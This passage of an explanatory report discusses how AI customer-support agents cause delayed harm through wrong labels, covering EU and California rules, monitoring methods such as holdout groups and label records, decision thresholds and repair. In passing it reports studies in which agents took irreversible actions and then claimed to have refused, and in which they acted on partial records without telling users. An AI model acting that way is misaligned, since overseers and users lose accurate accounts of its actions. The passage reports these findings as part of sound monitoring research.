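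The later rules are more relevant. A high-risk system must automatically record events so that people can trace how it worked. Its provider must monitor its performance after release, and the organisation using it must watch for risks. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must also limit the risk of biased outputs feeding into later inputs. A support agent has this kind of feedback loop if it draws new rules from its record of neglected customers.

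Ranking customers for support is not on the list, so a company could let an agent do it without meeting any of these duties. The duties would generally apply to an agent that ranks loan or job applicants, and probably to a model like the Dutch one for benefits. Whether they apply depends on how an organisation uses the system, so a label that was outside the rules could come under them later, for instance if a telephone company began using "low priority" to decide whom to offer credit.

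Even where the logging duty applies, it may not last long enough. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In the running example, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the record of the original decision before noticing the loss.

The duty to report serious incidents is limited to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination in lending could qualify, but losing a customer through months of slow replies would not.

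### California's right to reach a person

California has taken a more direct approach with AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, these businesses must let customers request a human agent through their website during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $5,000 per violation.

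A conversation with an employee could expose a bad label, but the employee would have to ask about the customer and be able to change the record. If the company's system shows the employee "low priority" before the call, the label may influence that conversation too.

The law also applies only once a customer makes a request, and a neglected customer may have stopped making requests. It may not cover business customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill described a customer as a natural person living in California.

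### Are these duties worth their cost?

Critics say the rules are too demanding and may still miss the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly bought time. This criticism has some merit, because companies are supposed to be able to show compliance by following official technical standards, but as of October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

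Business groups had a similar objection to the California bill. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called an earlier five-minute limit too rigid, and the final law is looser. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether any live employee would satisfy the rule or only one able to resolve the issue. The distinction matters for delayed failures because a company could answer within 15 minutes and still not help the customer much if its staff cannot correct a label.

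The strongest evidence against the critics comes from the Netherlands. In later advice to the tax authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself observed that the use of fraud signals had almost stopped after the tax authority switched off FSV. Some of those signals were surely worth investigating. An organisation that fears a fine may abandon useful classifications as well as harmful ones, and honest benefit claimants also lose if fraud goes unchecked.

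Defenders of regulation reply that clear, enforceable rules make markets work better. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that companies and citizens invest and trade more readily when they can depend on protections. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't show that any particular duty is worth its cost.

In the FSV case, the regulator accepted that fighting fraud was important but objected to how the tax authority did it. The authority could have recorded the results of investigations, deleted old tips and left the "fraud" box empty until someone had proved fraud. That would have taken little work compared with writing to 200,000 people afterwards. These changes would not have made FSV lawful, since it also needed a proper legal basis, but they would have removed some of the worst effects.

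The rules are harder to defend as a remedy for ordinary customer labels. The high-risk duties don't cover these labels, and the rights to correction and human contact only help customers who know enough to ask. A company could comply with all these laws and still lose the customer in the running example.

A company also cannot keep every record indefinitely just to help trace mistakes. Part of the FSV fine was for keeping personal data too long, and another part was for weak security, including the failure to log who had used the data. A company needs to keep the evidence behind a label for as long as the label affects someone, and it needs a reason to keep it any longer.

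## What monitoring would reveal a delayed failure in a live service?

A company that keeps the evidence behind its labels still has to notice a problem before the customer leaves. It will usually rely on scores for individual replies, error logs and customer surveys for warning, but all three can look normal while a label such as "low priority" drives good customers away.

### Why ordinary checks find nothing wrong

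A reviewer who scores replies one at a time will find that the agent answered each question politely, correctly and within the three days the company allows for low-priority accounts. The reviewer will miss the failure, which is in how this customer's treatment compares with that of similar firms.

Error logs record events, so they can miss the omissions that make up much of the harm here, such as the bug report that never reached an engineer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined a collection of silent failures by agents and found that most were omissions, in which the agent stopped and handed the task on.

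Tests can also keep passing for weeks while a live system fails. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and about 70% were found only because a person read the system's output. In one, a logging bug saved an error page among the day's source material, and the model turned it into a report of an industry crisis that never happened.

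Wu both ran the system and classified the incidents. He could include only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the longest-lasting ones may be missing. The system's user read the output and could tell when it was wrong. In customer support, the customer sees the slow replies but doesn't know that the label exists.

Averages also hide the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways live agent systems fail, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. In the renewal example, the label cuts the overall renewal rate only from 75% to 72%, a drop that a manager could easily blame on a price rise.

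Surveys overstate satisfaction if neglected customers stop answering them. Suppose 20% of customers get slow service and the rest get normal service. Of those with normal service, 90% are satisfied and 20% answer the survey. Of those with slow service, 50% are satisfied and 5% answer. The survey would show 88% satisfaction, although the true figure is 82%.

Unhappy customers do sometimes answer surveys, though. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held by NIST, the US standards institute, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant expected people either to ignore automatic surveys or to answer them only when unhappy. A customer annoyed by one bad reply may want to complain, while a customer who has waited three days for the fifth time may have given up. At the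 least, a company should compare response rates by label. In the example, a rate of 5% among low-priority customers and 20% among the rest would be a warning in itself.

### A record of each label

The easiest of the better methods is to store each label with its origin and log every program that reads it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can keep track of evidence, says that a memory system should record the source type, the time, the agent responsible, the supporting evidence, any transformation such as summarising, the confidence and later changes for each item it stores. It also recommends separating what the agent observed from what it inferred.

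For the customer in the running example, the record might look like this after eleven months.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Low priority |
| Kind of entry | Inferred by an agent, not stated by the customer |
| Evidence | One message asking how to export invoices |
| Confidence | 56% |
| Author and date | Support agent, 3 March |
| Changes since | None |
| Later readers | Routing program (6 times), discount agent (11 times), bug-report agent (once) |

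This record immediately shows that 18 later decisions relied on one short message. Without it, an investigator would have to reconstruct the history from logs, and the best frontier models find the first mistake in only about a quarter to a third of software and terminal runs.

The record can't show whether the label is wrong. Its confidence value may also be unreliable, since it comes from the agent that made the guess. And a record attached to the database field doesn't automatically cover the phrase "small account" in somebody's summary. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) address this last problem by recording a memory system's operations as a graph, so an investigator can follow a piece of information from one stored text to the next. They found that memory failures often came from particular operations, such as a step that lost information.

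Most of the effort goes into getting every program to log what it reads. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described logging across separate systems as a barrier, and a customer label may pass through a support tool, a sales database and an email program from three different suppliers. In a small pilot test, Ding and colleagues found that current memory software doesn't make available some of the fields needed for this kind of oversight. The EU's logging duties generally don't cover ordinary customer labels, so a company would be doing this work voluntarily.

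### Renewals by label and start date

A company can also group its customers by label and by the month they joined, follow them for a year or more, and count how many in each group are still customers after three, six and twelve months.

Grouping customers by start date matters because a snapshot of current customers leaves out everyone who has left. If neglected customers tend to leave in their first year, the low-priority accounts that remain after three years will mostly belong to people who never needed quick help. A snapshot would therefore make slow service look harmless.

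The most useful comparison is with similar customers who joined before the agent started labelling. The company can find them by having the agent label their old first messages, without acting on the labels. In the renewal example, this would reveal the drop from 55% to 40%.

This method mostly uses data the company already has, but it is slow and can't exclude other causes, such as a competitor launching a cheaper product for small firms in the same month. It also requires customers from before the label for comparison, and a company that has used the agent since its first day has none.

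### A holdout group

Random assignment deals with both problems. The company ignores the label for a randomly chosen holdout group of customers, so they differ from the remaining customers only by chance and in the service they get.

Suppose the company draws 200 of its 2,000 labelled customers at random and gives them normal service. After a year, 110 of them (55%) have renewed, compared with 720 of the other 1,800 (40%). The standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is

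√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,800) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

The gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 trials. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about 8 to 22 points. Slow service therefore lost the company between 140 and 400 of its other 1,800 customers, with 270 as the best estimate. The company's ordinary records showed only that the loss was between zero and 1,200.

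A smaller experiment might have been enough. The number needed in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two renewal rates. With rates of 55% and 40%, this gives about 170 customers per group. Because the company can compare the holdout group with all its other labelled customers, about 90 in the holdout group would do.

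Detecting small effects requires far larger groups. If slow service lowered renewals by only five points, the company would need about 1,500 customers in each group to detect the loss reliably, which is more than it has. With 200 held out, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Seeing no difference in a small holdout is therefore weak evidence that the label is harmless.

The holdout group also shows that the label predicts renewal apart from the effect of slow service. Its customers get the same service as unlabelled customers, but 55% of them renew, compared with 80% of unlabelled customers. Normal service keeps 15 more customers out of every hundred than slow service does, so it pays for itself if a renewal is worth more than about seven times the extra cost of serving one customer normally.

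The company can't use a holdout group to identify which customers the agent labelled wrongly. The experiment can also understate the harm if part of the service still uses the label for customers in that group. For example, if the routing program ignores the label but the bug-report agent reads it, the experiment measures only the effect of a faster queue. The company should choose the group when the agent first assigns the label, because a customer it has neglected for six months may already have decided to leave.

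In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) recommend hold-out sets mainly for retraining risk scores, because doctors who act on a score change the outcomes that the next model learns from. They would train the new model only on patients whose doctors never saw the score, just as the company could retrain on its 200 held-out customers.

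The best size for a holdout group depends on its purpose. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) balances the better score that a larger group allows against the number of people who go without the score's benefit. The paper describes conditions under which a best size exists and estimates it for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy.

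### A second judgment made without seeing the first

A holdout group measures the average harm, but a company also needs to find individual mistakes. It can have a second model or a person classify accounts without seeing the existing labels, then investigate the disagreements.

The company should remove the whole entry, not just its value. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to mark 20 fixed texts with and without an earlier low score in the prompt. Seven of the models gave lower marks when the score was included. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one task, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than how low it was.

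A second model can still be wrong when the first label is hidden from it. In the same researchers' compliance data, a second model working this way corrected only about a fifth of the errors. Its disagreements weren't very informative either, since it disagreed with 76 of the 222 wrong labels and 52 of the 219 right ones. Someone who investigated every disagreement would have found a wrong label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for cases picked at random. The second model was GPT-4.1, and a stronger one would probably do better.

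Newer evidence would probably help more than a newer model, so the second judge should read everything the customer has sent since the first message. But the company should remove its own replies and their dates, because a series of three-day waits would reveal the label.

Even the customer's messages partly depend on the label. People who expect slow answers write less, and an account with two messages in six months looks unimportant. A blind judgment is therefore most useful in the first few weeks, before neglect changes how the customer behaves.

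### Asking the agent what it believes

An agent can act on a wrong belief about a customer without mentioning it in a reply. To check for this, the company can start a separate call to the model, load the notes that the agent would use for a real request, and ask how large the customer is and what that answer is based on. It should then discard the answer so that the guess isn't saved to the agent's memory again.

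Two experiments suggest that direct questions reveal beliefs that agents don't state in ordinary messages. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In one version, three agents kept asserting the same false answer, and after each round the researchers privately asked each of the other seven for its answer. These seven gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%, so monitoring only the discussion would have missed most of the false answers.

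The setting was hostile, and without the three misleading agents only 0.6% of agents ended up with the false answer. But Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap without an attacker in their study of memory errors. One turn after the error, Qwen gave the false statement in response to direct questions 94 percentage points more often than in the clean version, and OLMo did so 77 points more often. The effect on ordinary replies was much smaller.

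The answers also seem to reflect the thinking that agents write down. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) questioned agents acting in simulated physical surroundings, and their answers matched their next written reasoning in 92% to 96% of cases. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what agents are thinking, because models sometimes cite the right evidence and then follow the wrong answer.

Asking an agent about a stored fact can reveal that it has lost the fact, but a correct answer doesn't show that it will use the fact when needed. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 125 cases. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. When asked directly, the systems recalled the stored facts up to 100% of the time, but they applied them to the later request in at most 14.4% of cases.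 The underlying model succeeded in 84% of cases when the researchers gave it the fact, so the systems mostly failed to retrieve the fact when it was needed.

By the same route, a support agent could correctly answer that a customer has four hundred employees and still handle its bug report as if it came from a sole trader. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, therefore uses three kinds of question. For the support agent, these could be:

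- a direct question, such as "Is this a small account?"
- a question with a false premise, such as "As this is a small account, which basic plan should we suggest?"
- a practical question that doesn't mention size, such as "How soon should an engineer look at this bug?"

Each question takes one extra model call, and the company gets its answers the same day. The method is particularly good at finding copies of a label that remain after somebody has corrected the database. It can't show which beliefs are true, so the company has to check them against another source, such as a public register of firms or a phone call.

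### Alerts for influential labels with little evidence

Once the company keeps label records, software can search them for labels that affect many decisions but have little evidence behind them. A simple rule would flag any label that has been read at least ten times since it was written and has only one independent source. This rule would have flagged the customer's label in the example well before the end of the year.

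The rule has to count sources rather than entries to avoid the double counting that the Dutch fraud list made easy. The number of reads can also be misleading, because the routing program reads the label only when the customer writes, and a customer who gives up stops adding to the count. Programs that run on a schedule, such as the one that sends discount offers, keep reading the label, so the alert should include those reads, even when they led the program to do nothing.

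A fixed rule might still flag nearly all of the 2,000 low-priority accounts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) points out that analysts who can't rank alerts by severity spend as much effort on trivial ones as on critical ones. The paper adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method that safety-critical industries use to decide which faults to deal with first.

A crude score for a label would multiply the chance that it is wrong by the number of decisions that depend on it. A label with a 44% chance of being wrong and 18 dependent decisions scores about 8, while one with a 5% chance and 50 decisions scores 2.5. The company could then weight each decision by its importance, because refusing to pass on a bug report does more harm than skipping a discount.

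Alerts need testing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* evaluates a failure detector by how much it improves on the best rule that ignores the content of the run. A company could similarly check whether its alert finds more wrong labels than a rule that flags the oldest labels.

The company should also test whether the alert works. Wu discovered that 67 checks had been running on empty text for months, and now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each check responds. To test customer labels, the company could send a one-line question from a fictitious firm with four hundred employees and measure how long the wrong label takes to trigger an alert.

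Such checks mostly protect against mistakes the company has already made. An audit of 15 of Wu's incidents found that the rule-based checks had prevented none of them but would have blocked 87% from recurring. The alert described here would not be triggered by a label with plenty of supporting evidence, even if all of that evidence were misleading.

### Getting an answer before the year is out

A year is a long time to wait for renewals, especially if the company changes its agent every few months. Early indicators can shorten the wait, but each one measures something other than renewals.

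Reply times are available within days. They show whether the label has changed the service, but not whether customers mind. Customers adjust their order sizes over weeks or months, as the restaurants in SMB Bench did when they cut their orders after short deliveries.

Repeat contacts are hard to interpret. A customer who writes again within a week may use the product heavily or may not have received a proper answer. One who doesn't write again may have solved the problem or given up, so a company that counts silence as success will treat customers who gave up as a sign that its service has improved.

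Before relying on an indicator, a company should check that the indicator predicts renewal among past customers. It should check labelled and unlabelled customers separately, because the two groups differ in many ways, and if they are combined, almost any of those differences will seem to predict renewal.

Even if the indicator predicts renewals, the company needs a completed holdout to learn whether a change in service that moves the indicator also moves renewals. Suppose it recorded which customers were still using the software on day 60.

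| | Normal service (holdout) | Slow service |
|---|---|---|
| Active on day 60 | 70% | 40% |
| Renewed, among active customers | 70% | 70% |
| Renewed, among inactive customers | 20% | 20% |
| Renewed, overall | 55% | 40% |

In these invented figures, equally active customers renew at the same rate whichever service they get, so activity on day 60 accounts for the whole gap in renewals. Each point of difference in activity corresponds to half a point in renewals. Because the gap in activity is larger, the next holdout could produce a result after 60 days with only about 40 customers per group. If active customers with slow service had renewed less often than active customers with normal service, activity on day 60 would miss part of the harm.

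An indicator can also become unreliable once people make it a target. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law. If managers reward activity on day 60, an agent might send reminders on day 58 that make customers log in without improving the service. At least some holdout groups should therefore run until renewal.

### How repeated looks raise false alarms

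A company with early indicators will be tempted to check its results every month, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose slow service makes no difference. If the company compares the two groups once, at the end, with the usual 5% threshold, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it compares them every month using all the data so far, and stops at the first significant gap, the chance over twelve comparisons is about 20%.

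Watching several indicators at once has a similar effect. Three indicators for each of four kinds of customer make twelve comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and nothing is wrong, there is still a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹²).

The simplest remedy is to choose one indicator and one date in advance. A company that wants to check every month can instead raise the threshold for an alarm from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm across twelve checks near 5%. The gap of four standard errors in the renewal example is well above that threshold.

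False alarms may not matter much if responding to them takes few resources. Giving a few weeks of normal service to customers who didn't need it wastes little compared with losing hundreds who did. Operators could reasonably investigate on weak evidence but require strong evidence before changing the service permanently.

### Cost, privacy, fairness and too many alerts

Cost is the most common practical objection. Participants in the NIST workshops described thorough monitoring as expensive and said that customers had little reason to pay for it. But the expensive parts are mostly those that need human attention, and these can be done on samples. If a reviewer takes ten minutes per account, a blind second judgment on 100 accounts takes about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000. In the example, the holdout group also prevents about 30 customers from leaving.

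Privacy is a harder problem because delayed failures seem to require long records. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify people even when their names are missing. Some methods need less data than others. A company can follow renewals by label and start date using only counts, which it can keep after deleting the accounts behind them. The label record needs a short description of the evidence rather than the full conversation, and the company can delete that description along with the label. Replaying an old decision does require the original text, so a company that deletes the text to protect privacy will lose some ability to investigate.

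Randomising service can seem unfair. In medicine, it means that doctors don't see a score that might have helped the patients who are held out. Chislett and colleagues think this is acceptable in some settings and clearly wrong in others. Withholding a Scottish score that predicts emergency admissions over the coming year is unlikely to do immediate harm, since doctors can still judge the risk themselves. But the researchers reject withholding the results of an American system that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes, even if patients consent, because someone could die.

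Ignoring a "low priority" label for some customers is easier to justify, because they get better service and the rest get what they would have got anyway. The objection still applies if the company tests a "high priority" label this way, because some customers who may urgently need help would wait longer for it. It also applies once the result is clear, because a company that knows slow service is driving customers away can't reasonably continue it for the sake of the experiment.

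Asking for volunteers would avoid the question of consent but spoil the comparison, because customers who accept an offer of faster support are probably those who still read the company's emails. Chislett and colleagues suggest randomising whole groups, such as hospitals or regions, so that everybody in one place gets the same treatment. This seems fairer to people who compare their treatment with others', but it usually takes more customers than randomising individuals to get an equally precise answer.

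More monitoring can worsen alert fatigue. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. Alerts about labels have an advantage here because the next step can be small and definite, such as a staff member phoning the customer to ask how many people will use the software.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from medicine or from experiments on agents. Rao and colleagues found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring live AI systems were still immature. Only the holdout group measures the harm that a label causes, but it is slow and provides no information about individuals, so it works best alongside quicker methods that provide this information.

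| Method | What it detects | How soon | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label record | Thin evidence and every later use | At once | Logging in every program | Whether the label is wrong |
| Renewals by label and start date | A drop after labelling began | About a year | Long-term tracking | Other causes of the drop |
| Holdout group | Average harm from the label | A year, or about two months with a tested indicator | Normal service for those held out | Individual mistakes and small effects |
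| Blind second judgment | Labels that another judge would not choose | Same day | Model calls or reviewers' time | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Direct questions | Wrong beliefs and leftover copies | Same day | Extra model calls | Facts that the agent knows but doesn't use |
| Alerts | Influential labels with little evidence | Once the label passes the threshold | Reviewers' time | Labels with plenty of misleading evidence |

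## How can an early decision be made less binding, and its damage undone?

An early guess does harm only once it changes how a company treats someone. The company therefore has to decide how certain its agent's "low priority" label must be before it slows a customer's service.

Suppose that neglecting a good customer costs the company 100, and that giving a low-value customer normal service costs it 20. If p is the probability that the customer is low value, slow service has an expected cost of 100(1 − p) and normal service an expected cost of 20p. Slow service is cheaper only when

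20p > 100(1 − p), which means p > 100/120, or about 83%.

The one-line question about invoices gives a probability of only 56%. At that level, slow service has an expected cost of about 44 and normal service about 11. The agent can record its guess, but the company should serve the customer normally. (An agent that counted the same message three times and arrived at 92% would wrongly cross the threshold.)

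The harm values assigned to the two mistakes are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the value for neglect is anywhere from 50 to 200, the threshold lies between 71% and 91%, and 56% is still too low. But if both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold drops to 50% and the agent's guess is good enough to act on.

### When one more question is worth asking

The agent could also ask how many people will use the software. Suppose 90% of low-value customers would answer "fewer than five", compared with 10% of the others. That answer would raise the probability that the customer is low-value from 56% to 92%, high enough to justify slow service, and any other answer would lower it to about 13%. Asking would reduce the expected cost from about 11 to 5.5, so it is worthwhile if the question itself costs less than about 6.

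Even a question that fully settled the matter would be worth only 11, the expected loss from acting now. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this maximum the expected value of perfect information.

A vaguer question could be useless. If low-value customers were only three times as likely as others to give a certain answer, that answer would raise the probability that the customer is low-value to just 79%. The company would then choose normal service whatever the customer wrote. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) explains that a question has no positive information value if its answer can't change the agent's beliefs, its authority or the value of its later actions.

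In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into an agent. For each question the agent could ask, a language model estimates how likely each answer is and how valuable the best action would be given that answer. The agent asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

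The method considers one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Two independent vague questions could raise the probability from 56% to 79% and then to 92%, but the agent would ask neither, because the first can't change its decision on its own. The result also depends on the model's own probability estimates.

Answers to an agent's questions may help more if they come early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each task and supplied it at different points in the run. On short tool-using tasks with an unclear goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% when they learned it three-tenths of the way through, and 40% when they never learned it.

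That result comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, and other tasks showed a weaker pattern. According to the paper's summary, answers after the midpoint did more harm than no answer, but the paper's data on software repairs contradict this. In those tasks, the success rate was still 71% when the goal was learned 90% of the way through, compared with 46% without it.

When the models could choose whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These models are now old, but a company would still be wise to have its agent always ask at first contact.

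The agent can send the question along with its answer about invoices so the customer doesn't have to wait, but the question still takes some of the customer's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can do other work while it waits for a reply, but that several tasks may compete for the same person's help.

### A class for undecided cases

The agent also needs a way to record that it hasn't decided. If the question about users costs 2, the figures above give four ranges.

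| Probability that the customer is low value | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 43% | Normal service, no question |
| 43% to 83% | Ask, with normal service in the meantime |
| 83% to 96% | Ask, with slow service in the meantime |
| Above 96% | Slow service, no question |

An "inconclusive" value in the priority field would cover the two middle ranges.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that asks customers questions, then classifies each case as fraud, scam or dispute, or marks it inconclusive, so that the right team can take over. If a customer seems vulnerable or wants to stop, the system moves them to another channel, such as a specialist phone line.

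The researchers compared the agent with the bank's old phone menu, using about 3,000 simulated customers based on transcripts of real calls. Classification accuracy improved by 20.0% to 30.6%, depending on the model. When human experts tested the agent, the gain was 16.0%.

These results support asking questions before routing a case. They provide little evidence about the inconclusive class, because Atreya and colleagues don't report how often the agent used it or what happened to those cases. The researchers also give no results from live customers, and since they scored the agent against the outcomes of old cases, it may have received credit for repeating some of the bank's mistakes.

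An undecided class also needs a sensible default. If the routing program puts "inconclusive" cases at the back of the queue, it handles them the same way as "low priority" ones.

### Labels that expire

Ding and colleagues note that an old memory can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as out of date. A company can deal with this by giving each label an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. After that, every program treats the label as missing, and the customer gets normal service until the agent decides again.

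Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts, but it usually doesn't justify acting on weaker evidence. A label that lasts one month instead of twelve may do a twelfth of the harm, but it also saves only a twelfth of the money, so the threshold stays at 83%. The threshold falls if the first month of neglect does unusually little harm. For example, if customers usually forgive one slow reply, a month of neglect might cost 1, while a month of normal service for a low-value customer costs 1.7. The threshold would then be 1/2.7, or 37%, and the agent could reasonably act on its 56% estimate.

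When a label expires, the agent should decide again from the customer's messages, without seeing the old label or any summary based on it. Even then it may repeat the mistake, as GPT-4.1 often did in the compliance experiment. A company could also require new evidence before the agent renews a "low priority" label.

Revisiting a decision often can make service unstable. A customer whose probability hovers around 83% might get quick replies in March, slow ones in April and quick ones again in May. Thermostats avoid such switching by using two thresholds. The company could likewise start slow service above 88% and stop it only below 75%. The gap makes service steadier, but some mistakes will last longer.

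Agents can also abandon correct decisions too easily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that users had falsely accused of making a mistake. Requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent reversed verified work cut over-correction by about 69%. Blocking destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again cut it by about 72%. A support agent could restore normal service as soon as a customer asks, since that takes few resources, but could look for evidence before recording a large account.

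### Fewer readers, and a person before irreversible steps

The routing program needs some measure of priority, but the agent that decides whether an engineer should see a bug report mainly needs information about the bug. If the company hides the label from that agent, a wrong label can't influence its decision.

Hiding labels reduces personalisation. For example, an agent that knows a customer works alone can leave out advice about managing a finance team's log-ins. The company can keep much of this benefit by passing on what the customer said, such as "I'm the only user", and withholding the label that another agent inferred.

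A person can check irreversible actions before an agent takes them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks a person before uploading a file, scrolls a page without asking, and has a language model judge "maybe" actions such as clicking a button.

The harness should enforce this check, because an agent's report of what it did may be unreliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents sometimes took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

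Neglect is hard to catch this way because no single three-day wait looks irreversible, and a reviewer would probably approve each one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that people who approve actions one at a time miss violations that build up over several steps, and proposes organising approval around consequences. A reviewer might then see that another delay would mean a fifth slow reply to a customer whose label is based on one message. Review takes staff time and delays the step, so a company might reserve it for refusals, cancellations and serious bugs.

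Making more actions reversible can also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had seen only part of the relevant records. In one setting, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one. Most agents that acted on a partial page of results told the user this in at most half of those runs.

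### The order of repair

Once the company learns that a label was wrong, it should restore normal service at once, which requires no investigation. The rest of the repair works best in this order:

1. Find every copy of the label and every later decision that used it.
2. Correct the source and all the copies.
3. Recompute whatever depended on the label.
4. Contact the people affected.

The search for copies comes first because the old value is the best clue to where they are. The label record and direct questions to the agents also help. If the company misses a copy, the agent's next summary may bring the label back. In the memory experiment by Xiao and colleagues, part of the error survived unless the repair covered both the conversation history and the stored memory.

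The company has to correct the label before it reruns later decisions, because otherwise the programs would read the old value again. It can then rerun the 18 decisions that used the customer's label and see which ones change. The bug report needs repair, but some of the 11 skipped discount offers may have been for products the customer couldn't use, and those can be left alone.

Recomputing also has to cover any general rules the agent drew from the account. The agent could infer a deleted rule again from the same records, so the company should mark those records as the result of slow service or leave them out when the agent next draws lessons.

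The company should contact the customer last, when it can explain what went wrong and what it has changed. If it writes sooner, it may have to send a second correction. The whole process might take an hour or two for one account. If a faulty rule mislabelled a thousand customers, the company should probably start with those whose trials are about to end.

### What remains after a rollback

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching copies of an agent's context and its controlled environment, so that the agent can return to a point before a mistake and try again. This is useful for work inside that environment, but it doesn't undo effects outside it, such as those on a customer.

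*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction between what an agent knows and what it has done. A program can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier step, but whether the agent's actions can be undone depends on their type.

| Type of action | Example from the support case | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading the account | None needed |
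| Reversible | Setting the field to "low" | Set it back |
| Compensable | Telling the customer that nobody will look at the bug | Send a correction and assign an engineer |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file the customer sent | None |

Correcting a refusal doesn't undo all its effects, because the customer has already read it and may have acted on it. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible. A company can often refund a customer, but the refund won't reverse a late fee that the customer's bank charged in the meantime.

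Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long database transaction into shorter ones. If the whole sequence can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that did. For a trip, that might mean cancelling the flight after the hotel booking fails. The cancellation makes up for the flight booking without erasing it, because other people can see the booking before it is cancelled.

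*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) applies a related idea to email. Its system returns the mail store to an earlier state, lets the operator repair it, and then replays users' logged actions. It also compensates for inconsistencies that users may notice, such as a message that has changed since they read it.

A company could do something similar with the customer's account. It would restore the records from the day of the first message, correct the label, feed in the later messages and compare the new decisions with the old ones. The differences would show what to compensate for.

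### Can agents carry out the repair?

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) built sagas into ordinary agent software. The program logs every tool call. When it detects an error, it retries the call, looks for an alternative, and finally runs compensating actions in reverse order.

In one test, an agent booked flights for three people one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The program succeeded in two of three runs. A version of *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance, succeeded in one, and agents without either system never succeeded. With a stronger model, every approach failed all three runs. The task was clearly hard, but three runs are too few to rank the systems reliably.

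The program by Perera and colleagues suits failed bookings better than wrong labels, because a wrong label may trigger no error. The program also undoes everything in its log, including steps that never depended on the mistake. If it can't find a compensating action for a step, it treats the step as having no side effects, which would be wrong for a sent email.
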